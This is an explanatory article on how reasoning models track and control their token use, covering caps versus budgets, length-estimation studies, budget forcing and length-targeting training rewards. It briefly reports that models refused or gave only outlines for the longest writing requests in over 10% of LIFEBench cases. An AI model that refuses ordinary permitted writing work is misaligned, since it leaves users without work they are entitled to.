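# Token-budget and context-length awareness in reasoning models

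## Tokens, limits and what a model can know about them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text, on average a little shorter than an English word, that the model represents as numbers. Token counts matter because providers charge by the token and every model can process only a limited number at once. Budget awareness is a model's ability to estimate how many tokens it has used, how many it may still use and how many it still needs, and to act on the estimate. It matters most for reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before the final answer, and for agents, which are models that repeatedly call tools such as a search engine and read the results until they finish a task.

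### One problem under a 512-token limit

A teacher asks a reasoning model how many boxes of 12 pencils a school must buy to give each of its 250 pupils three pencils. Without a limit, the model would write 650 tokens of reasoning, including a second check of whether to round 62.5 boxes to 62 or 63, and then a 50-token answer. But the company that runs the service has set a limit of 512 tokens, so the software stops the model in the middle of its reasoning and the teacher gets no answer.

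The largest limit on this exchange is the context window, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines as the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one request. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the window has to hold the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, tool results, tool descriptions and the answer being written, including its reasoning. The window is a million tokens on Anthropic's newer models and 200,000 on the others, so 700 tokens about pencils are far below the limit.

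The limit of 512 is a hard cap, which software enforces by cutting off the output, whether or not the model has any information about the cap. A token budget is an amount that someone tells the model to stay within, for instance by writing "use at most 500 tokens" in the prompt, and nothing stops the model if it goes over. Anthropic offers both, and its *Task budgets* calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The teacher's request could run under a cap with no budget, a budget far below any cap, or both with different numbers.

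A tight token cap can make a model less accurate when it reasons than when it answers directly. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave 1,319 school maths problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Under a cap of 512 tokens, it got 93.1% right when it answered directly and 56.9% when it reasoned first. Only 37.4% of the reasoning runs finished before the cap. Of those, 99.0% were right, compared with 31.8% of the runs that were cut off. The problems the model finished quickly were probably easier, so the 99.0% somewhat overstates how well it reasons. Still, the main problem was lack of room, since reasoning matched the accuracy of direct answers under a cap of 2,048 tokens, using 744 tokens on average compared with 153.

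An answer under a token cap can therefore be correct, incorrect or unfinished, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) proposes forecasting the probability of each outcome at a given budget. Accuracy among finished answers is a poor substitute. On the problems above, it would have been 99.0%, even though the system failed on more than 40% of them.

### Spent, limit and still needed

Three quantities decide whether the pencil problem fits:

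- S, the tokens the model has spent so far
- B, the limit
- R, the tokens it still needs to reach the natural end of its answer

The task fits if R ≤ B − S.

| Moment in the pencil problem | S | B − S | R | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0 | 512 | 700 | no |
| After 400 tokens, carrying on as before | 400 | 112 | 300 | no |
| After 400 tokens, skipping the double-check and answering now | 400 | 112 | 60 | yes |

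The last two rows differ only in what the model does next. S depends on what has already happened and B on the set-up, but R depends partly on what the model plans to do. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of budgets in agents, defines the same three quantities and calculates R from a recorded run, as the run's total cost minus the cost up to the current turn. This gives a definite number to check a forecast against, but only for one of the many runs the agent could have taken.

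S depends on a counting rule that someone else chose. In one prompt from *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), an agent's reasoning and code count toward its budget, but the task description and the environment's replies do not. Anthropic's task budgets also count tool results, so an agent that counted the tokens it wrote perfectly but left out those results would have the wrong S.

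It is easy to say that a model "knows its budget" and to mean any of the three. They come apart readily.

A model can have B and lack S. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for summaries of between 100 and 400 tokens. The prompt stated the target, and the summaries missed it by 109 tokens on average. When an outside counter interrupted the model at the end of sentences and wrote the running total into its text, the average miss fell to 34 tokens. The model seems to have missed the target mostly because it lacked a count of its own output. The counter did not help every model, however. The smallest in the study, Qwen3-4B, missed token targets by 61 tokens with the counter and 58 without it.

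A model can also know how many tokens it has used (S) and still be wrong about how many more it needs (R). Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs to five leading models, told them their usage at each turn and asked how much more the task would take. In all twenty pairings of a model with a test environment, the models guessed too low more often than too high.

A model can know R, the number of tokens it still needs, without knowing B, its token budget. Suppose someone asks a model to count aloud to 300, and each number takes two tokens. At 120 the model has 180 numbers left, or 360 tokens, which it can work out from its own text. If there is a cap of 512 tokens that nobody has mentioned, the software will stop the count at 256.

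### Why a language model has no built-in gauge

The ordinary design of a language model includes nothing that measures how many tokens are left, the way a sensor in a car's tank measures the remaining fuel. Following the pencil answer as the model writes it shows why.

A language model produces one token at a time. It passes the tokens so far through a fixed series of calculations and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Separate software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Only the text and the stored intermediate results, which save the machine from repeating earlier calculations, grow from step to step. The model keeps no separate count of tokens. The software running the loop already has the count, but it passes it to the model only if a programmer has set it up to do so.

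The model does get some information about place in the text. In a language model each token draws on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which scores how relevant each earlier token is, and most open models tell the tokens apart by rotary position encoding. This rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on their position. If R(m) is the rotation at position m, and q and k are the vectors for the token that looks back and the token it looks at, the score is

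⟨R(m)q, R(n)k⟩ = qᵀR(n − m)k

so only the distance n − m survives. By design, then, attention registers that one word stands 40 tokens before another and does not register whether the pair sits at the start of a book or near its end.

Attention designed to use only the distance between tokens still carries some information about absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found traces of it in all the models they studied. One cause is that a model turns its attention scores into weights by dividing by a sum over all the tokens visible so far. That sum has three terms at the third token and 200 at the 200th, so it varies with position. The effect weakens as the text grows, because each new term changes a long sum less than a short one. In Llama-3.2-3B, after accounting for distance, absolute position explained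 an extra 0.296 of the variation over the first five positions, 0.032 by positions 12 to 24 and 0.003 beyond position 200. These were small models reading texts of 256 tokens, and the measure concerns only attention scores, so the result doesn't settle what a large model can work out by other means. It does suggest that this cue has mostly faded within the first 200 tokens.

Models can learn to keep a count when training rewards it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding "tin" would take it to 46 and "aluminum" to 51, and the model starts a new line only for "aluminum". The researchers found separate representations of the characters used, the line width and the characters left, which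 are very nearly S, B and B − S. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found components in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track the distance to a goal length, both when the prompt states the goal and when the model has to infer it from earlier strings of equal length. In all of these cases, the limit was in the text, as an instruction or as a pattern of earlier lines, and the lengths were short, tens of words or at most 150 characters.

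A hard cap leaves no such pattern. It is a setting in a request to the serving software, so the same model with the same prompt can run under a cap of 512 tokens for one customer and 100,000 for another. The model may have learned from training data which limits are common, but it cannot have learned the limit on the current request. Unless somebody writes the cap into the prompt, as Anthropic does with the size of the context window for only two of its models, the model gets no sign of it until the output is cut off, when it can no longer respond.

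R is the hardest of the three because the rest of the answer does not exist yet. An answer ends when the software picks a special end token, and the picking is partly random. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports on 100 answers to each of 1,000 real chat prompts. For an average prompt, one answer in ten was more than 4.62 times the median length, and one in a hundred was more than 10.77 times the median. The proposed explanation is that the chance of stopping depends heavily on what the answer contains so far. For example, a model that has opened a bracket in structured data will hardly ever stop before closing it.

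Token use varies less on other kinds of work. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found maths the most stable of four kinds of prompt. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) measured a typical spread of about 35 tokens across ten answers to each of a set of school maths problems. Agents vary more in absolute terms because they run for longer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive of an agent's four runs on the same coding problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and *TokenCast* (2026) shows a similarly wide spread over repeated runs of GPT-5.4.

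So even a perfect forecaster who read the pencil problem before the first token could give only a range for R. The range should narrow as the trace proceeds, and the model can narrow it further by deciding to wrap up. A driver watching a fuel gauge has no similar way to shorten the road.

### Four places where the knowledge can sit

Return to the pencil problem at token 400, and ask where anyone might find the numbers.

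They can be held in an external program. The serving software has the exact values S = 400 and B = 512. It may also have a forecast of R, because some operators run a second, much smaller model that predicts the length of each answer so that short jobs can go first. The model doing the arithmetic has access to none of this. A system built this way can keep to its limits very well even if the model has no budget awareness.

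Counts can appear in text that the model reads. Examples are the running total that Xiao and colleagues inserted and the Budget Tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), which shows an agent its used and remaining tool calls at every round. The model then has to read a number and respond to it sensibly, which is a different skill from keeping count. Displayed counts also help with later estimates. In *Context Language Models* (2026), Shao, Shen and colleagues asked three models how long their current context was. A correct count placed partway through the text improved the answers, and it helped more the closer it was to the question.

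A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it works, can contain information about the remaining length. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe, a small linear predictor, to estimate the remaining length from the activations of several open models, and it did better than guessing the typical value. An outside observer can therefore sometimes estimate the remaining length even when the model hasn't mentioned it. Testing whether the model uses this information requires changing it inside the model and observing the effect. When Gurnee and colleagues altered a model's internal character count, its line breaks changed too.

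A model can show awareness of its token limit in what it writes or does. It might write "I have about 100 tokens left", or skip the double-check and give the answer. When the text contained no token count, the models that Shao and colleagues questioned tended to give the same few figures for long contexts, such as 6.2K or 9.8K tokens, which looks more like habit than measurement. A model's statements also may not match its behaviour. It could report the right number and still write past the limit, or finish in time because its training favoured short answers.

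Success in one of the four places is weak evidence about the others, so it matters where evidence of budget awareness was found. A model can copy a correct figure from a display without keeping an internal count, and it can have an internal count that a probe can read and still not stop in time.

A model with an accurate token count may have no representation of how the system it runs on works, just as a driver can use a fuel gauge to decide when to refuel without knowing how an engine burns petrol. Alternatively, the count might be an early part of a causal model of the hardware, software and rules the model runs on, meaning a representation good enough to predict what would happen if someone changed one of them.

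## Tests of whether models can count their own output

Xiao and colleagues tested whether models know how much they have written by asking them and checking the answers. The researchers had three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summarise US government reports, each time with a random target length between 100 and 400 tokens. They collected 1,000 summaries, gave each one back to the model that wrote it, and asked how many tokens it contained.

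### Asking a model how long its text is

They scored the answers by mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between two numbers, whichever is larger. If e is the model's estimate for a text, t is the true length and N is the number of texts, then

MAE = (|e₁ − t₁| + |e₂ − t₂| + … + |e_N − t_N|) / N

Suppose a model has written three summaries of exactly 200 tokens each and guesses their lengths as 190, 230 and 260. The errors are 10, 30 and 60 tokens, so the mean absolute error is 100 / 3, or about 33 tokens. Without absolute values, the errors from guesses of 100 and 300 for two such texts would cancel out, giving a mean error of zero. The same formula measures length control if e is the length the model wrote and t is the length the prompt requested.

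An average does not show how the errors are spread. A model that guesses 200, 205 and 295 also has an average error of 33, although two of its three guesses are within 10 tokens. In their tests of length control, Xiao and colleagues therefore also measured the share of texts within 10 tokens of the target.

All three models made larger errors on longer summaries, whether length was measured in tokens, words or sentences. Of the two Qwen3 models, the one that estimated length better also controlled it better. This is weak evidence of a link, since it rests on two models and longer texts may be harder both to estimate and to control. Llama provides stronger evidence because the comparison is within one model. It estimated words much better than tokens and also came closer to word targets, missing them by 33 words on average, against 109 tokens for token targets. One possible reason is that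 people often mention word counts in writing and rarely mention token counts, so models have more examples of word counts to learn from. But Qwen3-8B showed no such advantage, missing word targets by 61 words and token targets by 52 tokens.

A model that is handed back its summary judges the length of a finished text, whereas it would have to know S, the tokens spent so far, while writing. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing knowledge of S. It asked 26 models for texts of 128 to 8,192 words and told them to end each one with the number of words they had actually written, "rather than the instructed target". Most models' reports were closer to the requested length than to the real one. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested number even when its text was far from that length.

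OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported the length of their output more accurately than most models and also followed length instructions better. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues had models insert a marker after every 100 words. o3-mini and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the spacing close to 100 words at every text length, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left gaps of 50 to 800 words. Restarting the count every 100 words is easier than keeping one long count, and a model that does it well could work out its total by counting its markers.

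### Putting a running count into the text

Xiao and colleagues used an outside counter to give models a running total of their output, and added a few lines to the prompt to explain what the total means. Because the experiment supplies the number the models lack, it gives better evidence than a correlation. The counter helped Llama a great deal, but the results for the two Qwen3 models were more mixed.

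| Model and task | Average miss without counter | Average miss with counter | Within 10 tokens without | Within 10 tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, report summaries | 52.0 | 22.8 | 15.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, short biographies | 78.9 | 22.8 | 8.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, general questions | 59.8 | 61.0 | 9.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, report summaries | 58.2 | 61.3 | 11.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, short biographies | 80.5 | 93.4 | 8.2% | 35.7% |

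On summaries and biographies, the counter cut Qwen3-8B's average error by more than half, with almost no loss of quality as graded by another model. The lack of S therefore explains much of the failure on these tasks.

In the last three rows, the average miss grew even though many more answers landed within 10 tokens of the target. The counter helped many texts but must have sent some others much further off. Qwen3-8B's quality grade on general questions also fell, from 7.83 to 6.78 out of 10, and the researchers noticed that the model sometimes kept writing to reach the target length even when this made the answer worse.

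These models seem to have lacked a grasp of how to use the counter. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut Qwen3-4B's average miss with the counter from 61 tokens to 26 on summaries and from 93 to 14 on biographies. Qwen3-8B's miss on general questions fell to 10 tokens, and its grade recovered to 7.83. But on summaries with a word target, the example raised Qwen3-8B's average miss with the counter from 21 words to 51. Training on texts that contain the counter is another way to teach its use.

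Where the counter appears also matters. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt Markergen, an earlier multi-stage method that puts counts inside sentences. It used about five times as many tokens as their own method and produced worse text, probably because a number in the middle of a sentence disturbs what the model writes next.

### Longer answers and the exception of o3

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range than 100 to 400 tokens, with targets from 16 to 8,192 words. They measured each miss as a percentage of the target, because a 50-word miss is large for a short text and small for a long one. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed a 1,024-word target by 12% on average, a 2,048-word target by 43% and a 4,096-word target by 70%. o3-mini missed the same targets by 8%, 13% and 16%, but it missed an 8,192-word target by 66%. When models were asked for long texts, they mostly wrote too little. When the target was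 8,192 words, 15 of the 26 models averaged 4,096 words or fewer.

Bad counting would explain some of this, but models also refused the longest requests or delivered only an outline, in more than 10% of cases on average at 8,192 words. A model that refuses may still be able to count the words in its refusal. Length-following scores depend on the willingness and ability to write at length as well as the ability to count, so a poor score is weaker evidence of a missing S than a wrong self-report is.

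*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in English, Chinese and Korean, isolates counting more cleanly. The "token awareness" in its title refers to English words and Chinese or Korean characters, which do not correspond to a model's own tokens. One of its ten tasks covers length. In half of the items, the model counts the words in a string of 5 to 254 words, and in the other half it writes a sentence on a given topic with an exact number of words.

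People scored 98.2% on this task. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 93.7%, and the next best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, Qwen3-8B 31.0%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 28.7% and GPT-4o 18.6%. The task is hard because it requires counting to high numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.9% at counting how often a particular word appeared when the answer was never more than 10.

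How o3 did so well is unclear, but it may have numbered the words one at a time in its reasoning trace. Zhang and colleagues saw the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet use a similar method, writing a draft in its trace, counting the words, and revising the draft if the number was wrong. This helped with short targets but failed with long ones. Reasoning alone is not enough, since DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also reasoning models and did not do as well as o3.

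To number the words in a 200-word draft, a model has to rewrite the draft in its trace with a number beside each word, which takes several hundred tokens. This is practical for a short answer, but it can't track a token budget for the trace itself, because every token used for counting adds to the total. o3's result therefore shows that a model can learn the length of a finished draft, but leaves open whether the same model can tell how long its reasoning has been.

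The newest models tested in *TASE* date from the first half of 2025, and there seem to be no published *TASE* scores for later models.

### Asking for a shorter reasoning trace

A reasoning model usually uses more tokens on its trace than on its answer, and the simplest way to shorten the trace is to put a token budget in the prompt. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, when most models still reasoned at length only if told to think step by step. On their main example, an arithmetic problem about the hours a person spends on classes and errands in a week, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10.

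They called this rebound "token elasticity" and attributed it to the model returning to its usual style when it stops following a budget it cannot meet. They found the same pattern on college-level maths problems with both GPT-4o-mini and Yi-lightning.

Han and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini estimate a budget for each question before answering it. Across six sets of maths problems, the average output fell from 461 tokens to 149 and accuracy from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy dropped more on the college-level problems, from 78% to 70%. The method also shortened o3-mini's answers on those problems from 1,164 tokens to 678, with almost no change in accuracy.

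Verma (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. Verma asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on school maths problems under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

| Model | Requested | Used on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
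| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

Verma concluded that the budget was "advisory, not a control" and that both models drifted towards the length each problem needed. The differences in accuracy were no larger than the variation between seeds.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Han and colleagues compared a prompt that has a budget with one that has none, while Verma compared three budgets with one another and had no run without a budget. Nie and colleagues supply a rough baseline, because their Qwen3-8B averaged 744 tokens on similar problems when it had plenty of room. Compared with that baseline, a request for 1,024 tokens did not change the length, and a request for 256 cut it by about 40%, which is close to the saving for o3-mini. The set-ups differ, so the figure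 is only approximate, but it suggests that a tight budget shortens Qwen3-8B's reasoning without making the model keep to the budget.

Han and colleagues' own example shows the same thing, since the answer they present as a success used 86 tokens on a budget of 50. In both studies, the model seems to treat a small number as a request to be brief. A larger number increases the length, but by much less than it should. Quadrupling the request from 256 to 1,024 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning length by 70% and the larger model's by 42%.

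Verma judges models a little harshly when the token limit is loose. Verma counts 735 tokens against a limit of 1,024 as a 28% undershoot, even though the prompt asked the model to stay under the limit. The better measure is the share of problems on which Qwen3-8B went over, which was 82.5% at 256 tokens and 15.7% at 1,024.

Even the overshoot at 256 does not prove that the model lacked S. A model with a perfect count would also go over if its usual solution took about 430 tokens and it prioritized accuracy over length. In a separate run of Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, Verma set a hard cap of 256 tokens, which cut off every response before the final answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. Going over a soft budget was better for accuracy.

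The flat accuracy also reflects how easy the problems were. Both models answered about 90% or more of them correctly at every budget, so extra reasoning could improve little, and the budgets never pushed the traces far below a workable length.

### Newer models and longer work

Much of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and from texts of a few hundred tokens. Leading models are far more capable, and capability may matter here, since Qwen3-8B used the counter better than Qwen3-4B, and o3 and o3-mini did much better than the other models of their time.

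In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning, models wrote briefs under a limit of 3,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stayed under the limit in all 50 briefs and averaged 2,333 words, compared with 7,084 without a limit. Software cut overlong briefs only after the model had finished, so the model must have kept its briefs short because its prompt mentioned the limit.

Some other recent models exceeded the word limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went over in 27 of 30 briefs and averaged 3,654 words, although Claude Sonnet 5 never went over. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash went over in all 30 and averaged 5,239 words. Raising its reasoning effort did not help, as it averaged 4,922 words at the lowest setting and 5,453 at the highest.

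GPT-6 Astra complied well with the limit, but this is only modest evidence that it counts well. Its longest brief was 2,504 words, so it always left about 500 words or more unused, and a model with a rough sense of length can stay safe by aiming low. Older results show the same pattern. In *LIFEBench*, GPT-4o scored 97 out of 100 when told to write at most a certain number of words and 49 when told to write exactly that number. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit, but its briefs do not show whether it miscounted or gave the limit little weight. Asking each model how long it thought its brief was would distinguish between these explanations.

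In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could estimate the length of their own output on longer tasks. They gave six reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 4,095 for 12. After each model finished, they asked it how many tokens its solution had needed and divided the estimate by the true number.

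On average, the models overestimated their output by about 24% when their reasoning contained worries that the task was too big for their limits, and underestimated it by about 19% when it did not. High and low guesses partly cancel in these averages, so the typical error is probably larger. The change in the direction of the error is consistent with the models estimating from a general impression of difficulty rather than counting reliably.

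A percentage error of that size matters more in longer outputs. At 20%, a model that has written 400 tokens is off by 80, while one that has written 30,000 is off by 6,000, which is more than many final answers need. Igbinedion and colleagues asked for the count only after the work was finished, but a model working within a budget needs it while it can still adjust. None of these experiments stopped a leading model partway through a trace of that length, without a visible counter, to ask how many tokens it had used.

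## Training models to reason to a given length

Stating a length in the prompt gives only loose control over how long a model reasons. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that it gives almost no control over DeepSeek-R1. Developers who need firmer control can use external software that counts tokens and intervenes, or they can train the model to match a stated length. Both methods can produce answers of the right length, but only training can teach the model to control the length itself.

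### Ending or prolonging a trace from outside

The best-known outside method is budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025 with a reasoning model called s1. It relies on a special token that a reasoning model writes when it stops reasoning and starts its answer. The software follows three rules:

1. Count every token the model writes in its reasoning trace.
2. If the count reaches the budget, force the end-of-thinking token, so that the model starts its answer.
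3. If the model tries to write that token too early, block it, add the word "Wait" to the trace and let the model carry on.

Forcing a token is easy because software already picks every token. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a version in which, when the budget runs out, the software sets the score of every token except the end-of-thinking token to minus infinity, so it must pick that token.

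In the pencil problem, which took 650 tokens of reasoning, a budget of 400 would end the trace at token 400, and the model would answer from what it had worked out so far, so the teacher would still get an answer. With a minimum of 1,000 tokens, the software would stop the model from finishing at 650 and add "Wait", and the model might then recheck whether to round 62.5 boxes up or down. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used a strict form of this rule, adding "Wait" until the trace reached an exact number of tokens before letting the model answer.

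Because the software keeps track of both S and B, the model needs no budget awareness, and some experiments rely on this. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of which decisions about images and video need reasoning, recorded one trace of up to 2,048 tokens for each question. It then cut that trace at several points between 0 and 2,048 tokens and recorded the model's answer at each cut. The model "does not see its budget", so the results measure how much extra reasoning helps it but not whether it can plan for a limit.

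Adding "Wait" does not always help. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried budget forcing on several families of models and found that it improved results in some cases but not others. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced the word with a new token that got its meaning entirely from training. The learned token raised accuracy more than "Wait" did, but only where "Wait" already raised it. A better continuation token seems to make extra reasoning more productive when the model can benefit from it, and to do little otherwise.

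### Steering by a forecast of the tokens still needed

Budget forcing does not use R, the number of tokens the model still needs, so it can cut the model off in the middle of a calculation. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to predict R at every token, which lets software gradually steer an answer towards its end.

The training data is cheap to make. The researchers sampled complete answers from a fixed model, and a complete answer of L tokens shows that R was L − t after token t. Answers range from a few tokens to more than 32,000, which makes raw lengths awkward to predict, so the network predicts a compressed version:

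G = −(1 − γᴿ)

Here γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.999, G is about −0.06 with 60 tokens remaining, −0.26 with 300 and −0.95 with 3,000. The formula comes from reinforcement learning, where G would be the sum of small penalties, one for each future token, with later penalties counting for less.

To hit an exact length, the software shortlists the model's likely next tokens at each step. For each one, the network forecasts R, the number of tokens until the ending, and the software picks the token whose forecast is closest to B − S, the number of tokens left in the budget. Suppose 112 tokens remain. If "So" would probably lead to an ending in 100 tokens and "Alternatively" to one in 300, the software picks "So".

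On a version of *LIFEBench* that sets targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens instead of words, the method cut the average miss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 71% of the target to 44%. An existing method that revises the answer over eight rounds reduced the miss to 14%, and adding the network's forecasts reduced it to 6%. Larger models without such help did badly in a single attempt, with average misses of 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 135% for GPT-5.4.

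The same forecasts can also shorten reasoning by making tokens that lead to quick endings more likely. When steered this way, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved about 63% of school maths problems using an average of roughly 200 tokens, compared with about 6% under a simple cut-off at the same average length. The comparison favours steering because the researchers marked every cut-off answer as wrong, whereas budget forcing would have let the model attempt an answer. But steering didn't change the model and chose only among tokens to which it already assigned high probability, so the model must already have been able to write shorter correct solutions. Some of the gain from training a model for length may therefore come from making it use short solutions it could already write.

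Given only the question, the network's length forecasts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths were off by 27% on average, and by 15% once part of the answer existed. The network predicts the typical length of many sampled answers, which is easier than predicting the length of one. Its forecast tended to jump up at words such as "wait", "think" and "try", and down at "therefore" and "clearly", which is consistent with the use of "Wait" to prolong a reasoning trace.

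Steering made generation 4.55 times slower, or 1.9 times slower when the software ran the network only at steps where the next token was uncertain. Only the second network forecasts R, so the model that writes the answer becomes no better at budgeting. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts could also help train such a model, but leave that experiment to future work.

### Rewarding a model for hitting a target

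Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained the reasoning model itself. Their method, Length Controlled Policy Optimization, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 40,000 maths problems with known answers. Each round of training works like this:

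1. Add "Think for n tokens." to a problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000.
2. Have the model write several attempts at the problem.
3. Score each attempt for correctness and length.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with better scores than the others in their group become more likely.

The score is

r = I(correct) − α · |n_target − n_written|

where I(correct) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens and the model writes 1,400 and gets the answer right. It misses by 400 tokens, so the penalty is 0.0003 × 400 = 0.12 and the score is 0.88. A wrong answer of 1,400 tokens scores −0.12, and a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0. A correct answer of 600 tokens also scores 0.88, so the reward encourages the model to keep writing after it could have finished.

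The value of α determines how the reward weighs accuracy against length. Missing the target length by 400 tokens lowers the expected reward as much as a 12-percentage-point drop in the chance of a correct answer, so the reward favours going 400 tokens over whenever that raises the chance by more than 12 points.

Many users only care about an upper limit, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, with a different reward:

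r = I(correct) · clip(α · (n_target − n_written) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, and a correct one scores more if it is shorter, so padding no longer raises the score. If α is again 0.0003, correct answers of 600, 1,000 and 1,400 tokens score 0.62, 0.50 and 0.38 with a limit of 1,000 tokens.

The researchers tested the exact-length version, L1-Exact, at targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. They also trained it for 500 more steps to see whether its length control would improve.

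| Test material | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average error after 500 more steps | Root-mean-square error after 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 24% | 33% |

The 3% figure can mislead because it compares the average answer length with the target, so long and short misses can cancel out. The root-mean-square error avoids this by squaring each miss before averaging. At 18%, that error would mean a typical miss of about 180 tokens on a 1,000-token target. This is much better length control than prompting gives in a model without this training, but it is not precise enough to plan the last 100 tokens of a trace.

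Aggarwal and Welleck also compared L1 with the original DeepScaleR model using budget forcing, the method from s1. L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate at both 512 and 1,024 tokens. They attribute this partly to L1 fitting its reasoning to the space available, while budget forcing often cut a trace off partway through a step. L1-Max matched the accuracy of a version of DeepScaleR trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length targets, and L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate.

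The training changed how the model reasoned as well as how long its reasoning was. Words of self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token traces as in 512-token traces, and words that introduce a conclusion were 2 to 10 times as frequent. One problem in the study ended with adding 104,976 and 186,624. The 512-token trace got 391,600 and a wrong final answer, while the 3,600-token trace got the correct sum, 291,600, and the correct final answer. The longer trace also went back over its last steps, but a single pair of traces is not enough to establish whether the extra length prevented the addition error.

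### Putting markers of the remaining budget into the trace

L1 is given B in its prompt but has to keep track of S unaided. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *BudgetThinker* that a model needs reminders while it reasons. Their software inserts a control token each time the model uses another eighth of its budget, which is every 250 tokens for a budget of 2,000. Each control token indicates the fraction of the budget that remains.

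Using fractions lets the same eight markers work for every budget. If a marker came every 100 tokens, a budget of 500 would need 5 different markers and a budget of 1,000 would need 10, so the model would have to learn new ones as budgets grew. A marker for "one eighth left" does not specify how many tokens remain, but a model does not need that number just to decide when to start wrapping up.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate 41,000 worked solutions. They set each solution's budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50, then added the budget to the prompt and the markers to the solution. For instance, a solution of 1,234 tokens would get a budget of 1,250 and a marker every 156 tokens. Nearly every long solution therefore ends just short of its budget, so the model repeatedly sees the last marker shortly before the end of an answer.

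Reinforcement learning on 14,000 maths problems came next. Correctness made up 0.7 of the reward, the right format 0.15 and length the other 0.15. The length part was

max(1 − γ · ((B − n) / B)², 0)

where n is the number of tokens written. The γ here is a penalty weight, unrelated to the one in the Length Value Model, and equals 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for answers over it. On a budget of 1,000, a correct and well-formatted answer of 600 tokens gets 0.84 for length and 0.976 in total. One of 1,400 tokens gets nothing for length and 0.85 in total. L1-Exact's reward treats the two misses as equally bad, while this one makes falling short almost free.

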